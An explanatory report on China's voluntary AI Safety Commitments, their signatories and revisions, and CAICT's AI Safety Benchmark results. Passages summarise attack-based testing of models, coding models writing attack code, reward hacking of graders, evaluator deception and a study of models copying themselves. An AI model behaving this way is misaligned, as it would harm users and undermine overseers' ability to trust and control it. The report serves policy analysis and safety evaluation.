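# The AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance (December 2024) and the CAICT Safety Benchmark

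## What the companies promised: the text, the signatories and the later versions

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) launched the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), six voluntary pledges about how companies build, test and run artificial intelligence. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, endorsed them on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that follows the field. By July 2025 five more companies had joined, and a revised text with seven points had appeared.

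### The alliance, the think tank and the ministry

AIIA had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from a European standards office in China. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to CAICT's announcement of the revised pledges, republished as Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of MIIT, chairs AIIA's strategic committee. At the alliance's February 2026 meeting, Gan Xiaobin, a serving MIIT official, listed stronger industry self-regulation among the ministry's priorities.

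The preamble to the Commitments also uses the phrase "industry self-regulation". This is formally accurate, since no ministry issued the text and no law backs it, but a company that signs makes its promise to a body run by a ministry's think tank. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight, and cites a precedent. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. He says this work became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. One precedent is a weak basis for a forecast, but it helps explain why a company might take a pledge seriously even though it carries no penalties.

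Any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China must by law register it with the internet regulator, whether or not it has signed the commitments. This registration, known as filing (备案), includes a safety test. Companies had completed filing for 748 services by December 2025, according to official figures in 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest. The rules behind filing, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, focus mainly on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*. So when a signatory's chatbot passes a content test before launch, that may show only that the company obeyed the law.

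The word "safety" also poses a difficulty, because the Chinese title uses anquan (安全), which covers both safety (a system does no harm) and security (nobody can break into it or steal from it). English versions of the pledges therefore switch between "safety", "security" and the two together, while the Chinese uses the same word throughout. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI governance, uses anquan for AI, networks and data in a single sentence, and describes AI anquan as harder to test and its defences as still exploratory. The distinction matters when judging whether a company has kept its word, because good cybersecurity alone would satisfy a fair part of the Commitments.

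### The six commitments

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, preserves the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The text has about one paragraph for each pledge. The signatories call it their "code of conduct" and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but they do not name anyone who would carry out that oversight.

**Commitment I: safety teams and risk management.** Each company must put a named leader in charge of AI safety and set up specialised teams to assess risks. It must manage risk throughout a system's life, from development to deployment, and set out how it finds and deals with problems. An outsider could check most of this by asking for an organisation chart. The promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines", the risk levels against which a company measures its systems, is looser. The Chinese phrase,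 which the 2025 version keeps, is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", and each company decides what its needs are. The pledge also does not specify what should happen when a model fails to meet its baseline.

The same commitment covers open-source releases, for which companies promise "appropriate" safety measures. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can download them, alter them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Several signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete internationally mainly through open-weight models. A company could call a wide range of measures appropriate, such as withholding dangerous training data, testing how easily others can remove the safeguards, or merely adding a usage licence.

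**Commitment II: testing before release.** Companies promise that specialists will red-team their models before every release or update. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or unwanted output, to find weaknesses before others do. For large models, the priority is to test general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

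Companies promise to test their models before release and again before an update, but the commitment leaves almost everything else open. It sets no pass mark or minimum amount of testing, does not require outside testers or published results, and does not oblige a company to hold back a model if it finds a serious flaw. The stated aim is to improve "performance, safety, and reliability" together, so testing whether a medical model gives accurate answers counts as much as testing whether it will help someone make a poison. The listed fields fit the first kind of test better, and they do not include weapons or cyberattacks.

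Commitment III, on data, is the most concrete of the six. Companies must detect and deal promptly with data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data to change how the model behaves. They must also encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and stop models from leaking business secrets, private information or files that users have uploaded. A competent security auditor could check each item, and most large internet companies would have done much of this anyway.

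**Commitment IV: infrastructure.** The companies promise to monitor the software and hardware their AI runs on and to carry out "regular and dynamic" penetration tests, which are simulated attacks. "Regular" could mean weekly or once a year. They also promise an incident plan with emergency procedures, clear responsibility and improvements afterwards. Companies are to "identify and report" weaknesses, but the pledge names no recipient, so an internal memo to the head of security would seem to be enough.

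**Commitment V (transparency)** requires signatories to disclose their safety measures and give clear information on what their models can do, where they are suitable and where they fall short. Signatories must also tell the public about potential risks, "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". The words "or others" let a company choose almost any channel. A technical report with test results would meet the pledge, but read literally, so would a paragraph of warnings in the terms of service.

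**Commitment VI** covers frontier research. The companies promise to study the risks of bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (mostly robots). They also promise to share their findings publicly and build AI that helps with society's most pressing problems. Of the six commitments, this one comes closest to the worries about loss of control that dominate much international discussion of AI safety. But the companies promise only to research these risks, so one that found its agent hard to control could publish the finding, sell the agent and still keep the commitment.

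### Who signed

AGORA's list renders the companies' registered names word for word, so several of the 17 are hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". The table uses the familiar names and also includes the five later signatories that Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found in July 2025 on a new CAICT and AIIA website.

| Kind of company | Signed in December 2024 | Joined by July 2025 |
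|---|---|---|
| Internet, cloud and payment groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Tencent | none |
| Start-ups that build large language models | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI | none |
| Older AI specialists | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime | none |
| Telecoms and devices | China Mobile, China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary), Huawei | Honor, Vivo, ZTE |
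| Cybersecurity | 360 | Qi An-Xin, Sangfor |

The original list includes most of China's leading model developers, and Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, is conspicuously absent. In January 2025 Singer named Moonshot and DeepSeek as two Chinese firms whose new reasoning models could compete with OpenAI's o1. StepFun, another developer of large models, is also missing, although one of its founders, Zhu Yibo, signed an international scientists' statement on AI risk in July 2025.

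The five newcomers make phones, network equipment and security software, and none is known chiefly for frontier models, so they did not fill the gap. The growth to 22 companies has gone largely unnoticed abroad. China Daily's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still gives the number as 17.

### Set beside the Seoul commitments

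Seven months before the Chinese pledges, 16 companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs and a list of general good practice. Singer thinks the Chinese drafters took direct inspiration from it. The wording gives this some support, since both texts end a list of promises with the hope that AI will help solve the world's or society's greatest challenges. Outside researchers disagree about how much the similarity reflects shared thinking. The clauses compare as follows.

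| Subject | The Commitments | The Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones | Frontier models only |
| Risk assessment | Throughout development and deployment | Throughout, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Red-teaming | By specialists, before release or update | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" |
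| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with an explanation and examples |
| If a model goes past the limit | No provision | Set procedures; in the extreme, no development or deployment |
| Governance | A named leader and specialised teams | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Transparency | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | Much the same, plus a published safety framework and an account of how outsiders take part |
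| Data | Poisoning checks, encryption, access control | No specific provision |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident plans | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, chiefly to protect model weights |
| Open source | "Appropriate" measures | No specific provision |
| Deadline | None | A safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Penalty | None | None |

The rows on limits matter most. A Seoul signatory must set thresholds in advance for the risks it would find intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models come to them. If it cannot bring a risk back below the threshold, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, put that promise near the top. Seoul companies also choose their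 own thresholds, so they too can be lenient, but outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold more easily than to a baseline it keeps to itself.

The Seoul and Chinese signatories both promised red-teaming, but for different purposes. Singer describes both groups as promising it "to identify severe threats", a purpose that appears only in the Seoul text. Commitment II steers the Chinese companies toward testing reliability in hospitals, banks and courts, which is also sensible to test.

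The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure more fully than the Seoul text and includes a line on open source, which the Seoul text lacks. Singer attributes the missing red lines to Beijing's desire for AI to raise growth and its wariness, after its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years, of appearing to restrain the industry again. That is plausible, but it is his inference and no drafter has confirmed it. The lack of a deadline is partly a matter of form, since CAICT soon afterwards asked signatories to report on their work by 15 March 2025. The Seoul text set a deadline but no penalty for missing it.

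Three Chinese companies have signed both sets of commitments. Zhipu was an original signatory in Seoul, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined just before the Paris summit. These three have therefore promised to withhold a model whose severe risks they cannot control. The other 14 original signatories of the Commitments, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made no such promise by signing them. According to Singer, the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations does not explain why these 14 have not joined.

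### The 2025 Framework

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui led the presentation of a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Framework). This version carried the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that had introduced itself in Paris that February as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks, one of which is CAICT. At the Shanghai session, Huo Fupeng of the state planning commission said that the founders had set up CnAISDA with the government's support, the first public confirmation of this by an official.

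A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described the conference as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence and of whether "concrete commitments" would follow. The session's most specific result was the 2025 Framework, which keeps the first five points of the December 2024 text, changes the sixth and adds a seventh.

Commitment VI now includes a duty to prevent risks "in frontier fields". Companies are to strengthen their assessment of how people might misuse AI in such fields, and to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios". The text defines neither phrase. In his own remarks that day, Yu warned of misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the pledge does not mention them. Concordia AI reads the revision as a slight shift toward frontier safety, which is fair as far as misuse goes. However, the revision also removed the references to agents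 and embodied intelligence, along with the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which had at least touched on systems that escape human control. The new wording is about misuse by people, so a company could comply fully without checking whether its agents stay under control.

In Commitment VII, on international cooperation, companies promise to join global discussions on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying and handling risks. A single conference appearance might be enough to meet this promise. The rest of the commitment covers public education, skills training and the gap between countries with and without AI.

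It is unclear whether every company on the list has accepted the new wording. CAICT's published version is written on behalf of the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and it lists no companies. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the 2025 Framework into practice through disclosure and testing. That suggests it regards the existing signatories as bound by the revised text, which has seven points, although the version companies signed in December 2024 had only six.

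### Separate pledges on agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by AIIA, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter mentions the commitments in one clause, in a passage about the security scares that followed the spread of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, and gives neither the terms nor the companies' names. SESEC's detailed account of the AIIA meeting on 3 February doesn't mention agent commitments, though it covers a new joint initiative on green AI and six research products, including version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark, CAICT's series of model tests. Thirteen companies probably did sign something, but it is unknown what they promised or whether they are the same companies that signed in 2024.

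More is public about two pledges from other bodies. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal information, with 31 first signatories including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November 2026, CAICT and 19 other organisations issued a Self-Discipline Convention on the Development of Agents (智能体发展自律公约) at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. A federation of internet associations organised the drafting. The convention implements a government policy document that called for more self-regulation in the sector.

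The convention has eight measures, the first three of which are about connecting agents from different companies. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists them as trust systems, shared infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, industrial use and wide access. The security measure is more specific than anything in the 2024 text. According to 崔's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), participants are to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, control their behaviour, cut them off when they act abnormally, share information about risks and deal with incidents jointly. The dangers covered include agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or go out of control, which restores the concern that the 2025 Framework had dropped. But companies will only "strive" to ensure that the models, plug-ins and skills their agents rely on come from trustworthy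 sources.

快科技 names 18 of the 20 participating organisations. These include 11 of the 22 signatories of the Commitments, or companies from the same groups, such as Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax are not among those named, but the two unnamed organisations could include one or two of them.

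## What the signatories have disclosed about keeping the commitments

According to Concordia AI, CAICT gave the original signatories less than three months, until 15 March 2025, to send details of how they were carrying out the Commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used in safety evaluations. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, and gave two American documents, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as references. Both describe dangerous capabilities that a model might acquire, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to apply if a model acquires them.

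This follow-up went further than the pledge, since a company can keep all six commitments without writing such a framework. Concordia AI took it as a sign that CAICT was serious about putting the Commitments into practice. That seems right, but CAICT wanted the material to compile best practices for the industry rather than to audit companies, and contributors will naturally send in what they do well.

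### The disclosure website

The results appeared in July 2025 on a new CAICT and AIIA website, as short summaries of 43 practices. In its governance report of January 2026, CAICT says that 18 companies made disclosures that month, but does not name them. With 22 signatories, that is a high participation rate for a voluntary exercise. At least 13 of the original 17 signatories and at least one of the five newcomers must have taken part.

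CAICT mentions five kinds of material among the 43 practices: the structure of safety teams, risk-management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The first three belong to Commitment I, red-teaming to Commitment II, and emergency procedures mainly to Commitment IV. CAICT says the disclosures cover all six commitments, so they should also include data, transparency and frontier research, but it gives no examples of these. It also doesn't mention any test results or the evaluation datasets it asked about in March.

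Concordia AI looked at the site when it opened and found the entries "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies. An entry on safety baselines, for instance, is of little use to outsiders unless the company also publishes what those baselines are.

Elsewhere in its report, CAICT describes what some named signatories do, but it does not say whether the examples come from the website. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks to AI infrastructure, the services it provides and their uses. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform, model interfaces and web administration system, and runs penetration tests to find flaws such as unauthorised access. Tencent's Zhuque Lab has built a tool that can check 30 AI software components for weaknesses. These measures are specific enough for someone with access to verify, but the iFlytek and Tencent examples both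 fall under Commitment IV, where AI safety is closest to ordinary cybersecurity. CAICT also thanks Tencent and China Mobile for helping with the report, so its account of those two companies is not fully independent.

CAICT cites few Chinese examples for the most severe risks. Its example for everyday compliance is Alibaba, which has rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. But it again uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to show how a company might decide which frontier risks to accept. It cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and other groups outside China on testing whether a model is deceiving its evaluators. CAICT had asked signatories for their own methods ten months earlier. They may have sent little on frontier risks, or CAICT may have had material it chose not to use.

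### DeepSeek and the "second round"

Whether DeepSeek took part in this follow-up is disputed. Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025) that DeepSeek and some other key players were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the 2025 Framework. The opposing view is that the 2025 Framework was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had already reported in July on how it was keeping the original pledges.

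The 2025 Framework, as published in CAICT's announcement, lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence does not distinguish it from Alibaba, Tencent or any other company. There is also no sign that DeepSeek left the earlier list. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

The 2025 Framework is a full set of pledges, and only the announcement that accompanied it sets out future work.

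The records do not show whether DeepSeek reported anything in July 2025. It may well be one of CAICT's 18 unnamed companies, but it could equally be one of the four signatories missing from that number. Elmgren, Singer and Guest were probably wrong to treat DeepSeek as having stayed out of a new round of signing. Their broader point, that the real test is whether developers comply, does not depend on whether it did.

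### What companies have published under their own names

A named company's account of a particular model is usually more informative than an entry in a collection of common practices, but such accounts were rare when the website opened. The 2025 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* found that only 3 of 13 Chinese frontier developers had published details of their safety assessments. The signatories among the other ten were not in breach, because Commitment V does not require test results.

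Huawei published some results in September 2025, when it presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model retrained to refuse harmful requests. Huawei reported that the model blocked nearly 100% of ordinary harmful prompts, but only about 40% when users disguised the request, for example as role play. The 40% figure is more useful because red-teamers routinely disguise their requests, and a company that only wanted to look good could have left it out. However, Huawei counted politically sensitive speech among the harms, which Chinese rules already require chatbots to avoid, so the work helped it comply with the law at least as much as with Commitment II.

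In the same month, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, which included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek judged the model's own safety to be moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and better when combined with an external risk-control system. People who download the weights do not get that system and have to build their own. In Commitment II, signatories promise to red-team models before release. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, eight months before the paper appeared, so the paper is good evidence that DeepSeek tested the model but weaker evidence that it did so before release.

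Zhipu is the clearest case of a company changing a release because of a risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Zhipu warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. This goes further than the open-source clause of Commitment I or the testing promise in Commitment II requires. But two weeks is short, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how others modified the model once the weights were released. Zhipu has also signed the Seoul commitments, which deal directly with withholding dangerous models, so they may have influenced the delay more than the Chinese pledge did.

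ByteDance has announced organisational changes relevant to Commitment I's promise of safety teams. In August 2026 it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to its research unit Seed and its video app Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Two months later Seed set up its own Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). ByteDance told the Chinese business outlet Caixin that it wanted to align models with human intentions, make its agents safer and guard against frontier risks such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026).

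Seed is the first frontier AI laboratory in China to establish such a department, according to a report in The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, cited in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). Almost two years before, 17 companies, including ByteDance's cloud business, had promised specialised safety teams. Commitment I asks for teams that assess AI risks in general, so a company can keep it with a compliance office. CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have bodies for AI safety governance, but if The Paper is right, no Chinese frontier laboratory except Seed had a department devoted to alignment and severe risks by October 2026.

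Some signatories have also worked on reward hacking, in which a model finds loopholes that earn it rewards in training without properly doing the task. This matters for Commitment VI because an agent that has learned to cheat its grader may behave in ways its developers never intended. Zhipu needed more training environments for GLM-5.3 than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. It used a separate agent to grade the model's work, and counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek has its own methods for limiting reward hacking by agents, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026. Such work also improves the product, because a model that cheats in training does not learn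 the task, so a developer would have good reason to do it without any pledge.

None of these companies is known to have presented its work as a way of keeping the Commitments. Concordia AI reported later that month that Moonshot, which has not signed them, had also taken steps against offensive cyber uses of its Kimi models. A signatory's good practice is therefore weak evidence that the pledge caused it.

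In some cases the law is a more likely cause than the commitments. In July 2026 the internet regulator reported on the first phase of a compulsory campaign against abuses of AI, and listed measures that large companies had taken. Merits & Tree (2026), a law firm's digest, reproduces the list. Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking, and MiniMax was stopping people from using its AI to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek had added anomaly-detection algorithms to its data collection and preparation. This is close to the data-poisoning provision in Commitment III, but the campaign also targeted data poisoning.

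### Checking the companies' accounts

Outsiders can confirm some of what companies report about themselves. They could see whether Zhipu's weights appeared before the two weeks were up, and they should eventually be able to see whether ByteDance's new team publishes anything. Claims about testing are harder to check because the company decides which tests to run, which results to publish and what counts as a pass, and readers don't learn about the tests it left out. Huawei's 40% figure is believable partly because it is unflattering, but Huawei chose the prompts.

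It is also hard to tell whether a company that discloses nothing is keeping its commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on an earlier set of American pledges using what the companies had made public. Several received 0% for one of the commitments, which may mean that they did nothing to meet it or only that they published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify.

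Others can so far verify little of what is disclosed on CAICT's website. CAICT seems aware of this, since it wrote in January 2026 that testing, through controlled trials and work with third parties, could in future ensure that companies' disclosures are true and that their measures work. It is well placed to arrange such testing because it already collects the companies' reports and tests their models. But most of the test results it reports are anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, so outsiders can seldom compare a company's account of its own safety with its score.

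## What CAICT's safety tests show, and how they relate to the commitments

CAICT has run the AI Safety Benchmark since April 2024, eight months before the first companies signed the Commitments. It tests how models behave, so it can uncover problems that a company would not choose to disclose. In 2025 CAICT rated 11 of 15 coding models from three signatories as medium or high risk. However, there is no known rule for using a company's results to judge whether it has kept the Commitments.

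### How the benchmark works

CAICT and AIIA built the benchmark with more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities. Testers give a model prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour and record its responses. They can draw on over a million test items, according to CAICT's January 2026 governance report. CAICT groups the items under "bottom lines and red lines" (roughly, content that would break Chinese rules), data security and social ethics, and divides them further into more than 30 types of safety problem.

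Testers can make a request plainly or use one of more than 20 attack methods designed to get it past a model's safeguards. CAICT's AI industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, counts more than 80 attack templates instead, presumably because each method has several variants.

CAICT mostly reports scores as rates, such as how often a model refused a malicious request. For some uses it also gives a risk grade, based on how often the model hallucinates (states falsehoods as fact) in that setting and how much harm could result. CAICT's governance report doesn't give the cutoff between medium and high risk. CAICT advises developers to test for hallucination by checking whether an answer matches authoritative sources and whether it is consistent with the user's request and the earlier conversation. Its own tests probably use similar checks.

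Companies can volunteer their models for CAICT's tests. In March 2026 CAICT invited them to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, suggests that companies may take part in CAICT's evaluations so they can show good scores to potential customers. CAICT can test open-source models without the developer's help, since anyone can download them.

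### The rounds from 2024 to 2026

| Date | What CAICT tested | What it published or planned to publish |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Technology ethics, data security and content security | First-round results |
| Last quarter of 2024 | How nine multimodal models and seven language models withstood attacks | Scores without company names |
| May 2025 | Hallucination | Results for the first quarter of the year |
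| July and November 2025 | 15 open-source coding models | Risk grades and overall rates |
| Early 2026 | Agents that run on a user's own device | General findings |
| June and July 2026 (as planned in March) | Models and products that companies had registered, in areas including coding, smartphones and agents | Certificates and results |

The first round included a few questions about fears of AI escaping human control. They tested for "anti-human inclinations" and for what *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights". ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, has "Appeal for power" instead. The Chinese words for rights and power sound the same, but a model that seeks power is a more obvious danger than one that asks for rights. The round also included some questions about hazardous chemicals.

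Ding complained in that review that the scope had since shrunk, citing the May 2025 update, which covered only hallucination. In March 2026 he withdrew part of the criticism because he had overlooked the coding tests. Concordia AI still reached a similar view in April 2026, finding that the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucination and coding, a narrower range than the 2024 framework. CAICT did, however, test coding much more closely than it had tested any single topic before.

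All 15 models in one set had hallucination rates above 10%, though the rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT puts the rate for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, above 30%. These figures depend heavily on how hard the questions were, and a model that gets one in ten difficult questions wrong may do much better in everyday use. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same test than for predicting how often users will run into errors.

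CAICT reported other findings in November 2025. With Ant Group, a signatory of the commitments, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a filter that checked only the final answer would miss this material. CAICT also found that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% under attack. ChinAI quotes this finding without the model's name or the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

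### The coding test

The coding test is the best example of what the benchmark can show. CAICT tested nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It released results in July 2025 and published them in full on 24 November, in a longer report on AI safety.

CAICT's dataset for coding models has more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. CAICT made them by combining pieces of code from real open-source projects with malicious instructions. The items cover 14 common programming functions and use 13 attack methods. CAICT looked both for misuse, such as help with malware, and for ordinary failures, such as faulty code.

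| Risk grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Only four of the 15 models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been at medium risk or above. The totals don't support a firm conclusion about either DeepSeek or Zhipu, because those four could include all of either company's models.

The misuse results were worst when testers asked for new code. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, and 9.5% of outputs could have caused real harm without changes. Against more advanced attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. When testers gave the models existing code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. Models also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT considered the potential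 for misuse lower there.

Concordia AI does not say how many attempts these rates are based on. If CAICT used its whole dataset, the samples were large and chance would have little effect. The larger uncertainty is what each percentage is a share of. If the 9.5% is a share of all attempts, almost one request in ten produced something ready to use, but if it is a share of the working attack code, about 3% did. "Non-experts" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that CAICT recruited novices or that its testers wrote simple prompts as a novice would.

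The test included no foreign models, so it can't show whether Chinese coding models are easier to misuse than American ones. Writing attack code is only part of an attack. *AI Safety in China* reported that Shanghai AI Lab and its partners tested seven frontier models on more realistic networks in 2025, and none could get past defences such as web application firewalls. Both sets of results predate Zhipu's warning about the hacking ability of GLM-5.3. A refusal rate of 53.7% would be more worrying in a model that can carry out an attack than in one that can only write part of the code.

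Even so, the coding test is stronger evidence than most of what the companies have disclosed. The tester, not the developer, chose the prompts, and the results reflected poorly on three of the best-known signatories. The models were also open-source, so an outside laboratory could repeat the test if it had the same prompts.

### Version 2.0: agents and frontier risks

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which Concordia AI called its most comprehensive overhaul yet. CAICT's framework has five parts: content, protection against attacks, applications, sector scenarios and frontier safety. The sector scenarios cover fields such as energy, finance and transport. Frontier safety covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Version 2.0 also extends the tests to agents and the platforms they run on, which Concordia AI counts as a separate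 addition.

The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI gives no figures, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is. The pattern is plausible, though, because filing already requires content tests, and a model trained to avoid forbidden words may still follow an instruction to delete someone's files.

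CAICT had published little else under version 2.0 by April 2026. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would systematically test the full range of frontier and sector risks. The framework therefore covered much more than the published results did. CAICT takes deception seriously enough to include it in the framework, but its inclusion doesn't show whether DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models deceive people.

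CAICT's priorities may help explain the order in which it tests risks. In its November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to chatbots that leak data in certain industries, because such leaks are likely but do limited harm. It gave "medium-low priority" to loss of control over far more advanced AI, because it thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, so adding the subject to version 2.0 less than three months later was consistent with the ranking.

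The ranking makes sense for an organisation with limited staff and many faulty products to test. But tests for loss of control take time to develop, and a tester who waits until the danger looks likely may not have them ready. CAICT's industry report cites evidence that some of the relevant abilities already exist, including a Fudan University study in which 11 of 32 models could copy themselves. A model that copies itself in an experiment would not necessarily escape in practice, but testers can already measure this ability.

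Concordia AI was surprised that the November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. The "dangerous fields" in version 2.0 may be meant to cover these risks.

### Test results and compliance

Commitment II names no benchmark, so a signatory can keep it without submitting a model to CAICT, and scoring well on CAICT's tests is not enough to keep it.

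CAICT had promised "testing and verification" (测试验证) to put the 2025 Framework into practice, but in January 2026 it still described this as a future step. Its governance report mentions a Singaporean pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework, and the lessons were published in a report. CAICT describes no equivalent for the Commitments.

Poor results do not seem to affect a company's standing either, since the number of signatories had not fallen six months after CAICT first released the coding results.

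It would be hard to judge compliance from the current scores, because Commitment II commits developers to testing, while the benchmark measures the finished model. A developer might have red-teamed a high-risk coding model thoroughly, found the weakness and released the model anyway, which the pledge allows. A low-risk model could also have come from a developer that did no testing. Some of the 15 coding models may have been released before their developers signed the commitments.

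If the three companies' models failed to resist nearly half of the malicious rewriting requests in the coding tests, either the companies' own testers had missed the problem or the companies had decided to accept it. It is fair to ask which, and the companies could answer by publishing what they found before release.

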